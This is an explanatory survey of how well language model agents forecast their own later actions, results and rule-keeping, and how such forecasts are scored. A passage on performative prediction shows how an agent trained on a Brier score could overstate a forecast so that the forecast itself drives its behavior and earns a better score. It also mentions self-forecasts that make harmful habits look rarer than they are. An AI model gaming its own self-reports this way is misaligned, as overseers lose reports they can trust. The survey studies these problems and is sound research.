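# How well language model agents predict their own later actions in long tasks

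## What is an agent predicting when it predicts its own actions?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, and sees the result. A single task can take hundreds of actions. Before or during the task, someone can ask the agent what it will do next, whether it will succeed, how much the work will cost and which rules it will follow. The answer is a self-forecast, a statement by a model about its own later behavior or results that people can check against what happens.

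People want an agent to predict its own actions so that they can decide when to step in, set a budget, and rely on what the agent says it will do when they delegate work to it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) adds that behavioral tests cover only a small part of the situations a model meets after release, and that they cover long tasks with tools least of all, so a developer may want to ask the model how it would behave instead.

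### The loop and the run

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes this loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, facts about the computer it is running on, and the user's request. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words stored as numbers, and feeds them to the model. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, which form either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, Codex runs it, appends the result to the prompt, and queries the model again with the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a message without requesting a tool call.

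One complete attempt at a task, from first action to last, is a run. (Papers also write trajectory, rollout or episode.) Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, use a compact notation for it. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which contains everything it has seen and done so far:

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here each $o$ is an observation, such as the contents of a file or an error message, and each $a$ is an action. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the history, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The environment, such as a file system or test suite, then returns a new observation $o_{t+1}$, and both the action and the observation become part of the history.

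At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Two runs with the same history can therefore diverge at the next step. A developer can remove this source of chance by always taking the most likely token, but the environment would still vary. For example, a server might time out, a colleague might change a file, or a test that usually passes might fail.

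The model can also use only a limited amount of the history. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one query, which must hold both input and output. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation passes a set threshold, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the original. After that, the model chooses its actions based on a condensed version of $h_t$. By step 200, a sentence the agent wrote at step 3 may survive only as part of a summary, or not at all. Losing this information is one of several ways a long run can change the behavior that was forecast.

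### A bug to fix

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to find out why some invoices come out a cent too high. Before changing anything, the agent writes that it will reproduce the fault with a short script, edit one file, `invoice.py`, run the tests, and leave the configuration alone. It writes the script and sees the wrong total. It then edits `invoice.py` and runs the tests, but one fails. The agent changes a rounding setting in the configuration file, runs the tests again, sees them pass, and reports that it has fixed the bug.

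The company is invented, but real coding agents are often given a similar procedure. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the programs developers wrap around a model to make a coding agent instruct it to work in about this order: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. Restrictions on what the agent may change are also common. The prompt in *DARS* (2025), a method that has coding agents re-sample their actions, asks the agent to make minimal changes, and only to non-test files.

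Was the agent's statement a bad forecast? It was right about the script and the tests, and wrong about the configuration and therefore also about editing only one file. But a single run is one draw from many possible runs. Say that after the first edit the tests pass in 70% of runs and the agent stops there. In the other 30% a test fails, and the agent then goes to the configuration half the time and back to `invoice.py` the other half. The best available forecast at that point is

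$$\Pr(\text{edits configuration}) = 0.30 \times 0.50 = 0.15$$

The agent had a 15% chance of changing the configuration, and in this run it did. A forecast of 15% would still have been correct. The prediction "I will leave the configuration alone" omits that chance, yet it would have looked right in about 85 runs out of 100. A good forecast of an agent's behavior is therefore a probability distribution over what it might do. Judging such forecasts requires comparing many of them with their outcomes, using a scoring measure suited to probabilities.

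### Five targets of prediction

Asking this agent about itself could mean asking any of at least five different questions, and a model might answer one well and another badly.

The smallest prediction target is the model's answer to a single prompt. For example, an experimenter can show the model the error message and ask whether it would blame the rounding or the tax table if asked for the cause. The experimenter then asks for the cause in a separate query. No unexpected tool result can come between the prediction and the answer, and the experimenter can repeat the second query as often as needed to find out how the model actually answers.

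A habitual rate is how often an agent does something across many runs. For example, it could be how often the agent edits configuration files when a test fails after its first fix, across all the bugs it might meet. Blandfort and Pawar divide an evaluation into conditions and measure a rate in each. In their test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, a condition is one subject in a multiple-choice exam, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back. The model then has to predict that rate. Even if it correctly predicts a rate of 15%, that doesn't settle whether the behavior will occur in a particular run.

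The third target is the result of a task and the resources it uses. If $Y = 1$ means success and $Y = 0$ means failure, the forecast of the result is $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid h_t)$, which the forecaster can revise as the history grows. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ask for this probability before a model attempts a task, after each tool call, and after it submits its answer. They care most about the early forecasts, because even a failed attempt uses resources, and an agent that foresees failure can decline to start. Resource forecasts predict a quantity, such as the number of tool calls, tokens or dollars. Neither kind of forecast requires the agent to predict which steps it will take. The invoice agent could correctly predict that it would succeed within twenty tool calls but be wrong about which files it would change. It could also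 follow the steps it had described exactly and still fail, if the company checks the fix against invoices the agent never saw.

With the fourth target, the next several actions, the forecaster does have to get the route right. If it has to name the actions from step $t$ to step $t+K$, it faces this distribution:

$$\Pr(a_t,\dots,a_{t+K} \mid h_t) = \sum_{o_{t+1},\dots,o_{t+K}} \; \prod_{k=0}^{K} \pi(a_{t+k} \mid h_{t+k}) \; \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(o_{t+k} \mid h_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1})$$

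The first product covers the agent's own choices, and the second covers the environment's responses, where $P$ is the probability of each response. The sum runs over every way the environment might respond. An agent that forecasts its own actions three steps ahead therefore has to forecast the test suite's results too. The difficulty grows with the forecast horizon, which is the number of steps between the forecast and the predicted behavior.

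A language model has no list of upcoming actions to read out when it is asked to predict what it will do. Even its next action can be hard to predict, although the same model will choose it, because asking for a forecast adds a question to the history. The model then responds to a different text from the one it would have acted on. Yu and colleagues formally distinguish the distribution a model produces when asked to forecast from the distribution from which it acts, and note that in general the two differ even for the first action.

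A forecast of actions also needs a rule for what counts as each action. Liu and colleagues classify writing or running new tests after a patch as validation, but treat running the project's existing tests as a separate activity outside the standard plan. Under that rule, an invoice agent that ran only the company's existing tests would not have validated its patch, though most people would agree that it had "run the tests".

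The last kind of prediction is whether the agent will keep a rule. A rule such as "Leave the configuration alone" applies at every step, so a single breach makes the forecast false, and a longer run gives more chances for one. If an agent had a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of keeping it through 60 steps would be $0.99^{60}$, or about 55%. Real steps are not independent, and the risk of a breach tends to be concentrated at particular moments, such as just after the failed test. An agent that bases its forecast on how it behaves at a typical step will miss those moments. Rule-keeping can also be predicted as a habitual rate, and Blandfort and Pawar include policy violations by agents among the behaviors whose frequency they ask models to predict.

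### Three uses of one sentence

The invoice agent might write "I will run the tests" in three different situations. In the first, a monitoring program pauses the agent after its edit and asks what it expects to do next. In the second, the agent writes the sentence as the third item on its own to-do list. In the third, the company's developer writes, "I'm leaving for the day and will ship whatever you hand me, as long as it's tested," and the agent replies with the sentence.

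The wording of a sentence about the future does not settle whether it is a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or even a threat, and notes that a speaker can use "I will read that novel" to make a promise. A first-person sentence can also express an intention. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* discusses "I am going to fail this exam", which a worried student might say as a prediction and a rebellious one might say to announce what he means to do.

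*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957), the source of that example, distinguishes estimates of the future from expressions of intention by the justification a speaker would give for them. An agent that says it will run the tests because it did so in nine of the last ten similar tasks is citing evidence for a forecast. If it instead says that the edit may have broken something else, it is giving a reason to run them, which makes the statement part of a plan.

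Thompson's (1998) best-known illustration, in *Intention*, is of a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but if one doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. A forecast works like the detective's list. Once the invoice agent has changed the configuration, its forecast that it would not do so is wrong, even if the change was sensible.

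The agent could repair the mismatch with its plan by undoing the change and returning to what it had written, or by concluding that the failed test had made the old plan a poor one and writing another. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) argued against treating a plan as a program to execute. They saw it as "one resource among others in continually redeciding what to do", and they sorted the reasons for departing from a plan into contingencies and opportunities. For someone on the way to the kitchen to fetch a pen, a closed door is a contingency and a pen on a nearby desk is an opportunity. The failed test was a contingency. An old test that already reproduced the invoice fault would have been an opportunity, since the agent could have skipped its script.

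Current agents have this flexibility built in. Codex has a tool solely for updating the model's plan, and Liu and colleagues describe the plan in a coding agent's instructions as advisory and unenforced. How much revision is legitimate depends on the design. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) distinguish several kinds of plan, including predefined plans, which the agent follows without replanning, and sequential plans, whose remaining steps it may revise after each result. Going to the configuration file violates a predefined plan but may be allowed under a sequential one. Under the grading instructions in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), an agent may also replan when necessary, and is then judged on whether it followed the revised plan.

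The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that plans are typically partial and that people fill them in as circumstances change. But he also holds that people tend to keep their plans without constantly reconsidering them. This stability lets them coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

In this report, a commitment is a statement by which the agent undertakes to act in a certain way and invites others to rely on it. The closest human case is the promise. According to the entry on promises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the obligation a promise creates is unusual in two ways: people take it on voluntarily, and they owe it only to those they promised. If the invoice agent had found a reason to skip the tests, it could have rewritten its own to-do list without anyone's permission, but the developer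 who had gone home relying on its reply would have had grounds to complain, because only she could release the agent from what it had told her. Whether a language model can owe anybody anything is a separate and harder question, but either way, people can rely on what it says and be worse off when it doesn't follow through.

One sentence can serve more than one of these purposes. A researcher can score a to-do list that the agent wrote as a plan as if it were a forecast, as long as they don't count every sensible revision as a failure of self-knowledge. Unlike a weather forecast, an agent's forecast can also affect what it predicts, because it stays in the history the model uses to choose later actions, at least until a summary replaces it. An agent that writes "I will run the tests" may become more likely to run them. To avoid this influence, an experimenter can copy the run at the chosen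 step, ask the copy for a forecast, and let the original continue without the forecast in its history.

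## How is a self-forecast scored?

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, forecasts an 80% chance of success before each one, and succeeds at five. Its forecasts were clearly too high. Several measures are needed to score how bad they were, because forecasts can be too high or too low on average, fail to separate likely successes from likely failures, or both.

### Ten forecasts of 80%

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated agent says 80% a hundred times, it succeeds in about eighty of those cases. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the forecasts into bins of similar probability, takes the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

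$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \bar{c}_m - \bar{Y}_m \rvert$$

Bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ forecasts, with average forecast $\bar{c}_m$ and success rate $\bar{Y}_m$. All ten forecasts in the example fall into one bin, so the ECE is $|0.8 - 0.5| = 0.3$.

Overconfidence is the mean forecast minus the true success rate, here +0.3. Unlike ECE, it shows the direction of the error. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at 22% of tasks, an overconfidence of 0.55. Blandfort and Pawar apply the same subtraction to how often a model shows a habit, and call the result signed bias. If the habit is harmful, a negative value means that the model's forecast makes it look better than it is.

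The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Each of the five successes contributes $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and each of the five failures $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$, which gives an average of 0.34. An agent that had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. The reason becomes visible when the expected score splits into two parts. If the true chance of success is $p$ and the forecast is $c$, then

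$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-Y)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

The first part, 0.25 in the example, comes from chance in the outcome, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second part, 0.09 in the example, is zero only when $c = p$, so a forecaster does best by stating the probability it believes. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Discrimination is the ability to distinguish tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. If an agent gives all ten tasks the same forecast, whether 80% or 50%, every comparison is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

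If the agent instead says 90% for the five tasks that succeed and 70% for the five that fail, its AUROC rises to 1, but its ECE rises to 0.4 and its Brier score is 0.25, the same as if it had said 50% for every task. A manager could use these forecasts to choose which five tasks to delegate, but one who used them to budget for failures would set aside too little money. A researcher can also correct the forecasts afterwards by mapping 90% to a higher number and 70% to a much lower one, whereas no such mapping can separate ten identical forecasts.

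### What a constant guess scores

Many self-forecasts are yes-or-no statements, and the percentage that are right can be a misleading score when one outcome is rare. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) shows this problem with the question of whether a given edit to a prompt would change the model's answer. If the answer changes in only 5% of cases, a model that always predicts "no change" scores 95%. Likewise, an agent that breaks a rule in one run out of fifty is right 98% of the time if it always predicts that it will keep the rule, but it gives no warning of the run in which it breaks it.

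Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each score with that of a dummy predictor, a rule that knows how often each outcome occurred overall but nothing about the individual case. It gives the most common answer to a yes-or-no question and the average to a question about a rate. Skill is what remains:

$$\text{skill} = \text{score} - \text{score of the dummy predictor}$$

A predictor that always says "no change" has a skill of zero. For rates, the score is one minus the squared error. The ten forecasts of 80% score 0.66 and the dummy predictor scores 0.75, so the skill is the difference of −0.09.

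The dummy predictor has an unfair advantage because it uses the overall rate, which nobody knows until the outcomes are in. A forecaster with negative skill may still rank individual cases well but give probabilities that are too high or too low overall, so AUROC is worth checking too. The maximum possible skill is also low when the dummy predictor does well. If the baseline is 95%, a perfect forecaster has a skill of only 0.05.

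A constant guess can also score well on calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had agents do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and estimate the run's chance of success after choosing each action. For an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful runs. Predicting 5.7% at every step would give an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, better than the untrained agent's 0.419 and 0.250, but would not help distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Hathidara therefore attributes much of the improvement in these two measures after training to the agent learning the base rate.

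### How predictable the behavior is

Randomness in the agent's behavior also limits how accurate a forecast can be, and this limit is called the noise ceiling. In the invoice example, the agent stopped after its first edit in 70% of runs, went on to the configuration file in 15%, and returned to `invoice.py` in 15%. Someone who knew these probabilities exactly and had to name one next move would be right 70% of the time. An accuracy of 65% may sound mediocre, but here it would be close to the best possible.

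Experimenters can estimate the ceiling by running the agent repeatedly from the same history and measuring how often the runs make the most common move. The rate at which pairs of runs agree can be lower than the ceiling, because a forecaster can always predict the most common move, but some runs make other moves. Two invoice runs make the same move with probability $0.70^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.535$, compared with a ceiling of 0.70.

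For habitual rates, the noise comes from measurement. Blandfort and Pawar score a model by the correlation between its predicted and measured rates across conditions. Each measured rate is estimated from a limited number of samples, so even a forecaster who knew the true rates would not reach a correlation of 1. They use simulation to estimate the correlation such a forecaster would reach, report results as a fraction of that value, and drop cases in which the behavior is too noisy or too nearly constant to rank. Taking more samples raises that value, but not the 70% limit on predicting a single move.

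Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 short office tasks. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all disagreement came from the models. The sequences of tools had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates, agreed at 0.69, and at only 0.52 on deliberately vague tasks. Fewer than 5% of the final replies matched word for word. The ceiling on a forecast's accuracy thus depends heavily on how much detail the forecast has to get right. An agent can hope to predict that it will search the mailbox, and perhaps what it will search for, but almost never the exact wording of its final reply.

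The ceiling also depends on the model. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that required looking up several documents, and counted between 2.3 and 4.2 different action sequences per ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent and Llama 3.1 70B the least. Both studies repeated tasks from the beginning, but a forecast made at step 60 needs a ceiling measured from step 60. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes a consistency measure of this kind, which compares behavior only where the interaction histories are identical.

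### Is the forecast about this model?

If an agent gives a 90% chance that it will run the tests after an edit, and it does so in 90% of runs, the forecast is accurate and useful. But it may not be evidence of self-knowledge, since most coding agents run tests after an edit and anyone familiar with them could have given the same number. Blandfort and Pawar separate accuracy from self-knowledge by keeping the information fixed and varying who makes the prediction or whom the question is about.

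One control is to have another model predict the same target. The own-model advantage is how much better a model predicts itself than the other model predicts it. For a fair comparison, both need the same material, because a forecaster given the exact test questions will usually beat one given only a description. In one version, Blandfort and Pawar use Claude Sonnet 4 as a fixed outside analyst. They tell it which model it is profiling and give it the same record of past behavior that the model itself receives.

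The generic-agent question asks the same model how often capable AI agents in general, rather than "you", would do something, with no other change to the wording. If this answer predicts the model's behavior just as well, asking the model about itself has not improved the prediction. However, a model might answer the general question by working out what it would do itself, and the control would then hide real self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also check which model's behavior a given model's answers fit best. Answers that drew on self-knowledge should fit the behavior of the model that gave them better than that of other models.

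The simplest control asks no model anything. It predicts the target model's rates from the average measured behavior of the other models, and so shows how much the situation alone explains. Let $r_{\text{pool}}$ be the correlation between that average and the target model's behavior, and $r_{\text{max}}$ the noise ceiling. The share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is then roughly

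$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{r_{\text{max}}}\right)^2$$

The measure of how much opportunity a test gives a model to show self-knowledge is about 0.04 for tests of capability, where models tend to find the same subjects hard, and up to about 0.97 for tests of whether agents keep to a policy. A model that shows no self-knowledge about which subjects it finds hard has therefore had almost no opportunity to show any.

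Most of the positive correlations that Blandfort and Pawar first found fail at least one of these controls. Zeng and colleagues deliberately leave such controls out of their skill score, which credits a correct self-report whether it came from inside access, cues in the prompt, or general knowledge of language models. Leaving them out is sensible for someone who only wants a reliable warning, but not for someone deciding whether to ask the agent or an observer that is cheaper to run.

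### Easy tasks and late steps

Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each, succeeding nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. It forecasts a 90% chance of success on every easy attempt and 10% on every hard one. Its AUROC over all twenty attempts is 0.90, a high score, but within each task it is 0.5 because all the forecasts are the same. The forecasts distinguish the easy task from the hard one, but not the successful attempts at a task from the failed ones. They would help someone decide which tasks to delegate, but not whether to stop a particular run halfway.

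An agent that makes a forecast at every step can also get credit for knowing how far along it is. In Hathidara's ALFWorld experiment, 20.1% of the untrained 7B agent's runs succeeded, but they supplied only 5.7% of the steps because failed runs were much longer. Late steps therefore came mostly from failed runs, so a forecaster could rank steps well by lowering its forecast a little at each step, without reading anything. Late forecasts can also be easy because the task is nearly done. An agent that is holding the right object and is one move from where the object belongs needs very little foresight to forecast success confidently.

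Hathidara separates these influences by calculating the AUROC in four ways, which differ in which forecasts they compare:

- The pooled AUROC compares every step of a successful run with every step of a failed one, whatever the task and whatever the step.
- For the between-task AUROC, each step receives the average forecast for its task, so only differences between tasks can count.
- The within-task AUROC compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes the difficulty of the task.
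- The depth-matched AUROC compares attempts at the same task at the same step number, which removes the position in the run as well.

Hathidara also scores a baseline that ranks steps only by their number, with earlier steps always higher. The results below are for the untrained 7B agent.

| Comparison | All steps | First three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.740 | 0.689 |
| Between tasks | 0.884 | 0.825 |
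| Within a task | 0.651 | 0.606 |
| Within a task, equal depth | 0.633 | not given |
| Step number only, pooled | 0.817 | 0.499 |
| Step number only, within a task | 0.750 | not given |

Counting steps predicts the outcome better (0.817) than the agent's own forecasts do (0.740 pooled), so the pooled value alone doesn't show that the agent can judge how its run is going. In the first three steps, when the step number carries almost no information, the agent is good at telling tasks apart but only slightly better than chance at telling attempts apart. The within-task value of 0.606 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.515 to 0.696, because only the 20 of 128 tasks with both successes and failures could contribute to it. The depth-matched value of 0.633 is the best evidence that the agent could predict the outcome of a particular attempt, though it is modest.

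### Asking inside the run or in a copy

All of these measures compare a forecast with what happened afterwards. If asking for the forecast changed what happened, a good score could mean that the agent followed its own forecast. Barkan and colleagues ask the agent for its probability of success after every tool call, during runs of up to 70 calls. Their prompt also tells the agent that they are evaluating its estimates, not its success. An agent that keeps writing "20%" might give up sooner or try a different approach.

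The experimenter can avoid this by putting the question to a copy of the run, called a forked run, as long as the copy has its own version of the files and databases the agent has been working on. The experimenter can also let several unquestioned copies continue from the same step and count how often each behavior follows. Those frequencies supply both the target for the forecast and its noise ceiling. Zeng and colleagues build training examples in a similar way. They pick a point in a recorded conversation, alter the context there, and replay the model to the end. The method is harder to use when an agent acts on the outside world, because the experimenter can't copy everything the agent affects, such as a customer who has just received an email.

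In the closest experimental comparison, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a questionnaire about their attitudes and intentions regarding a specific behavior, then a task that measured it. In one condition the completed questionnaire stayed in the conversation during the task, and in the other the task began in a fresh session. For sycophancy, the correlation between stated intention and behavior was +0.47 in the same session and −0.07 across separate sessions. For honesty, measured by how the models handled their own confidence, the correlation between stated attitude and behavior fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. Pooled over the tasks, two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across separate sessions.

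Kocielnik and colleagues also found that the visible questionnaire had altered the models' behavior. Models described their sycophancy similarly in both conditions (a correlation of +0.59), but their actual sycophancy in one condition was unrelated to that in the other (−0.02). They advise asking in a separate session whenever the answer is meant to predict behavior after release. Their result does not transfer directly to forked runs, because a fresh session contains none of the earlier conversation, while a fork preserves it up to the question. The models were also stating general attitudes and intentions, not forecasting their next steps.

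*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of a model seeing its own earlier answer. A model chose between two latitudes for a city, received advice attributed to another model, and then chose again. Its first answer was either visible or replaced with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the advice was blank. An agent that can read its own earlier forecast may hold to it in the same way, though this experiment tested answers rather than forecasts.

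Asking a model how confident it is seems to have little effect when the model answers at once, and more when later turns can build on what it wrote, as they can in a long run. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were equally accurate on eight tasks with and without a request for their confidence, although the request slightly shifted the internal probabilities of models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), asking for a confidence score along with the answer made models easier to talk out of that answer in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. None of these experiments compared a tool-using agent's answers to the same forecasting question inside its run and in a fork, so the size of the effect on such an agent is unknown.

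The wording of the question can affect a forecast even when the question is asked in a fork of the run. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* found that approving, critical and even irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised the confidence models reported, while the reported numbers tracked the models' internal probabilities less closely. Forecasts from differently worded prompts are therefore hard to compare.

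The Brier score can also reward a wrong forecast over an accurate one when forecasts influence their own outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the assumption that forecasters cannot affect the event back to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. Suppose the invoice agent's forecast $c$ that it will run the tests stays in its history and raises the chance that it does so to $0.5 + 0.4c$. The forecast that stays accurate once made is about 83%, since $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.83 \approx 0.83$. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call this a fixed point in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The expected Brier score at this fixed point is 0.139. If the agent forecasts 100% instead, it runs the tests in only 90% of runs, but its expected score is 0.10, which is better because lower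 Brier scores are better.

An agent that isn't rewarded for its score has no reason to exploit this, but training it on the score would give it one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for events with two outcomes, and with a limit on the forecaster's influence, some scoring rules make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the fixed point. No such rule exists for more than two outcomes, and an agent nearly always has more than two possible next actions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* studies a different remedy, in which the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each of several possible actions and receives a score based on the action that then occurs.

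### Matching a list of steps to a run

When a forecast is a list of actions, the scorer must decide whether the list came true before applying any of these measures. Google Cloud's documentation page *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines several ways to compare an agent's tool calls with a reference list. For a self-forecast, the reference list can be the agent's own declared plan.

The invoice agent planned three steps (script, edit, tests) and took five, because after the tests failed, it edited the configuration and ran the tests again. Exact match requires the same calls in the same order with nothing added, so the plan scores 0. In-order match allows extra steps between or after the planned ones, so the plan scores 1. Any-order match would give 1 even if the agent had run the tests before editing anything. Recall, the share of planned steps that happened, is 3 out of 3. Precision, the share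 of actual steps that were in the plan, is 4 out of 5.

In-order match gives this run a full score even though the agent edited the one file it said it would leave alone. A list of steps doesn't include actions the agent will not take, so a prediction that it will leave a file untouched needs a separate check.

Oota and colleagues use an ordered match. A program strips the declared plan of text that names no action, then searches the run for each remaining step using rules written for each benchmark. It counts the plan's structure as preserved only if every step it can check appears in the declared order. They report whether the agent completed the steps (plan adherence) separately from whether it kept their order. Longer plans are less likely to pass this all-or-nothing test. If each step independently had a 90% chance of a match, a three-step plan would pass 73% of the time and a ten-step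 plan 35%. A pass rate that falls with plan length therefore doesn't prove that agents follow each step less faithfully.

The order of actions can also be arbitrary. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) includes a case in which two independent calculations feed into a third. Comparing the calls position by position gave a score of 0.33, while a model acting as judge gave full marks because the two independent calculations could be done in either order. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) raises the opposite problem with comparing only types of action. This ignores their arguments, so editing the configuration counts as the same action as editing `invoice.py`. The paper instead has a separate model read two complete runs and decide whether they reached the same outcome. This method suits forecasts of outcomes better than forecasts of steps, since very different steps can lead to the same outcome.

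A model judge can handle paraphrase and harmless reordering, but it also makes errors. On a set of research tasks, the judges in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, one of which assesses plan adherence, agreed with human annotators an average of 73.1% of the time. When the judges scored the same runs again, their agreement with themselves was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a way to identify judges that only appear to detect faults. Mohammadi planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults. It could not have detected them, because its input was the same as for the fault-free runs, which it flagged equally often. When told to check each step, the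 same model flagged every fault of those types and none of 100 clean runs. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate of flags on clean runs from the rate on faulty ones. For a judge that checks whether an agent followed its plan, this requires testing on runs where the agent followed the plan as well as runs where it didn't.

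## Can a model predict its answer to a single prompt?

Language models can be trained to predict simple features of their own short answers, such as the second letter. Without this training they do it poorly, and even with it they fail when the answer is long. Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts itself well is using information that no other model could have.

### Training models on their own answers

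Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) in *Looking Inward*. They told a model to suppose it had received a prompt, such as the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", and asked for the second letter of the answer it would have given. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. If it completed the sentence with "Fuji" in a separate session, the right prediction was "u". They also asked whether the answer would be an even number, or whether it would favor the option that brought in more money. They asked for a feature of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the word "suppose" and simply respond to the prompt.

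They then fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further, on about 30,000 examples of its own behavior. The examples came from six sets of prompts, and the test used six other sets. The accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Before fine-tuning, only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only barely. The models did poorly partly because they refused about half of the hypothetical questions before fine-tuning, and each refusal counted as an error. Even after fine-tuning, GPT-4o did no better than always guessing the most common answer on some features, such as the third word of its answer.

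To test whether the models had learned anything about themselves that another model couldn't, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's answers, predicted them correctly only 31.8% of the time, although it was the stronger model in general. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own answers and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. More training data did not help much, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested, predicted its own answers better than another model did by only 0.8 percentage points.

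The trained models could also partly predict how often they would give their less likely answers, though the training examples had contained only the most likely one. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A calibrated forecast would give a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". On this kind of question, the average gap between Llama's forecasts and its actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training, while the second model's training reduced the gap only to 21.3. Llama's advantage over the second model was clear for first words and second letters, but not for which of several options Llama would choose.

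A model could score well by memorizing facts about itself during training. Binder and colleagues tested this by changing the behavior of the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no prediction questions included. On prompts where its answers had changed, the altered model's predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%, so its predictions had partly followed the change in its behavior. However, models lost this ability when the second round of training used more examples.

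Models did no better than the constant guess when asked about longer answers, such as the sentiment of a movie review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their response. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, meaning that it works out internally what it would answer and then extracts the feature. It can do this for a short answer like "Fuji", but the sentiment of a review may depend on hundreds of words the model has not yet written.

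### Untrained models and three ordinary questions

Users usually ask an agent about itself without first training it to answer. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) tested 15 models this way on three kinds of question.

In the first test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In another session, it saw candidate words and had to say which ones it had listed. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. Ezra and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing, but the models had not listed most of the candidates, so a model that always said "no" would have scored more than 50%. The models instead said "yes" far too often.

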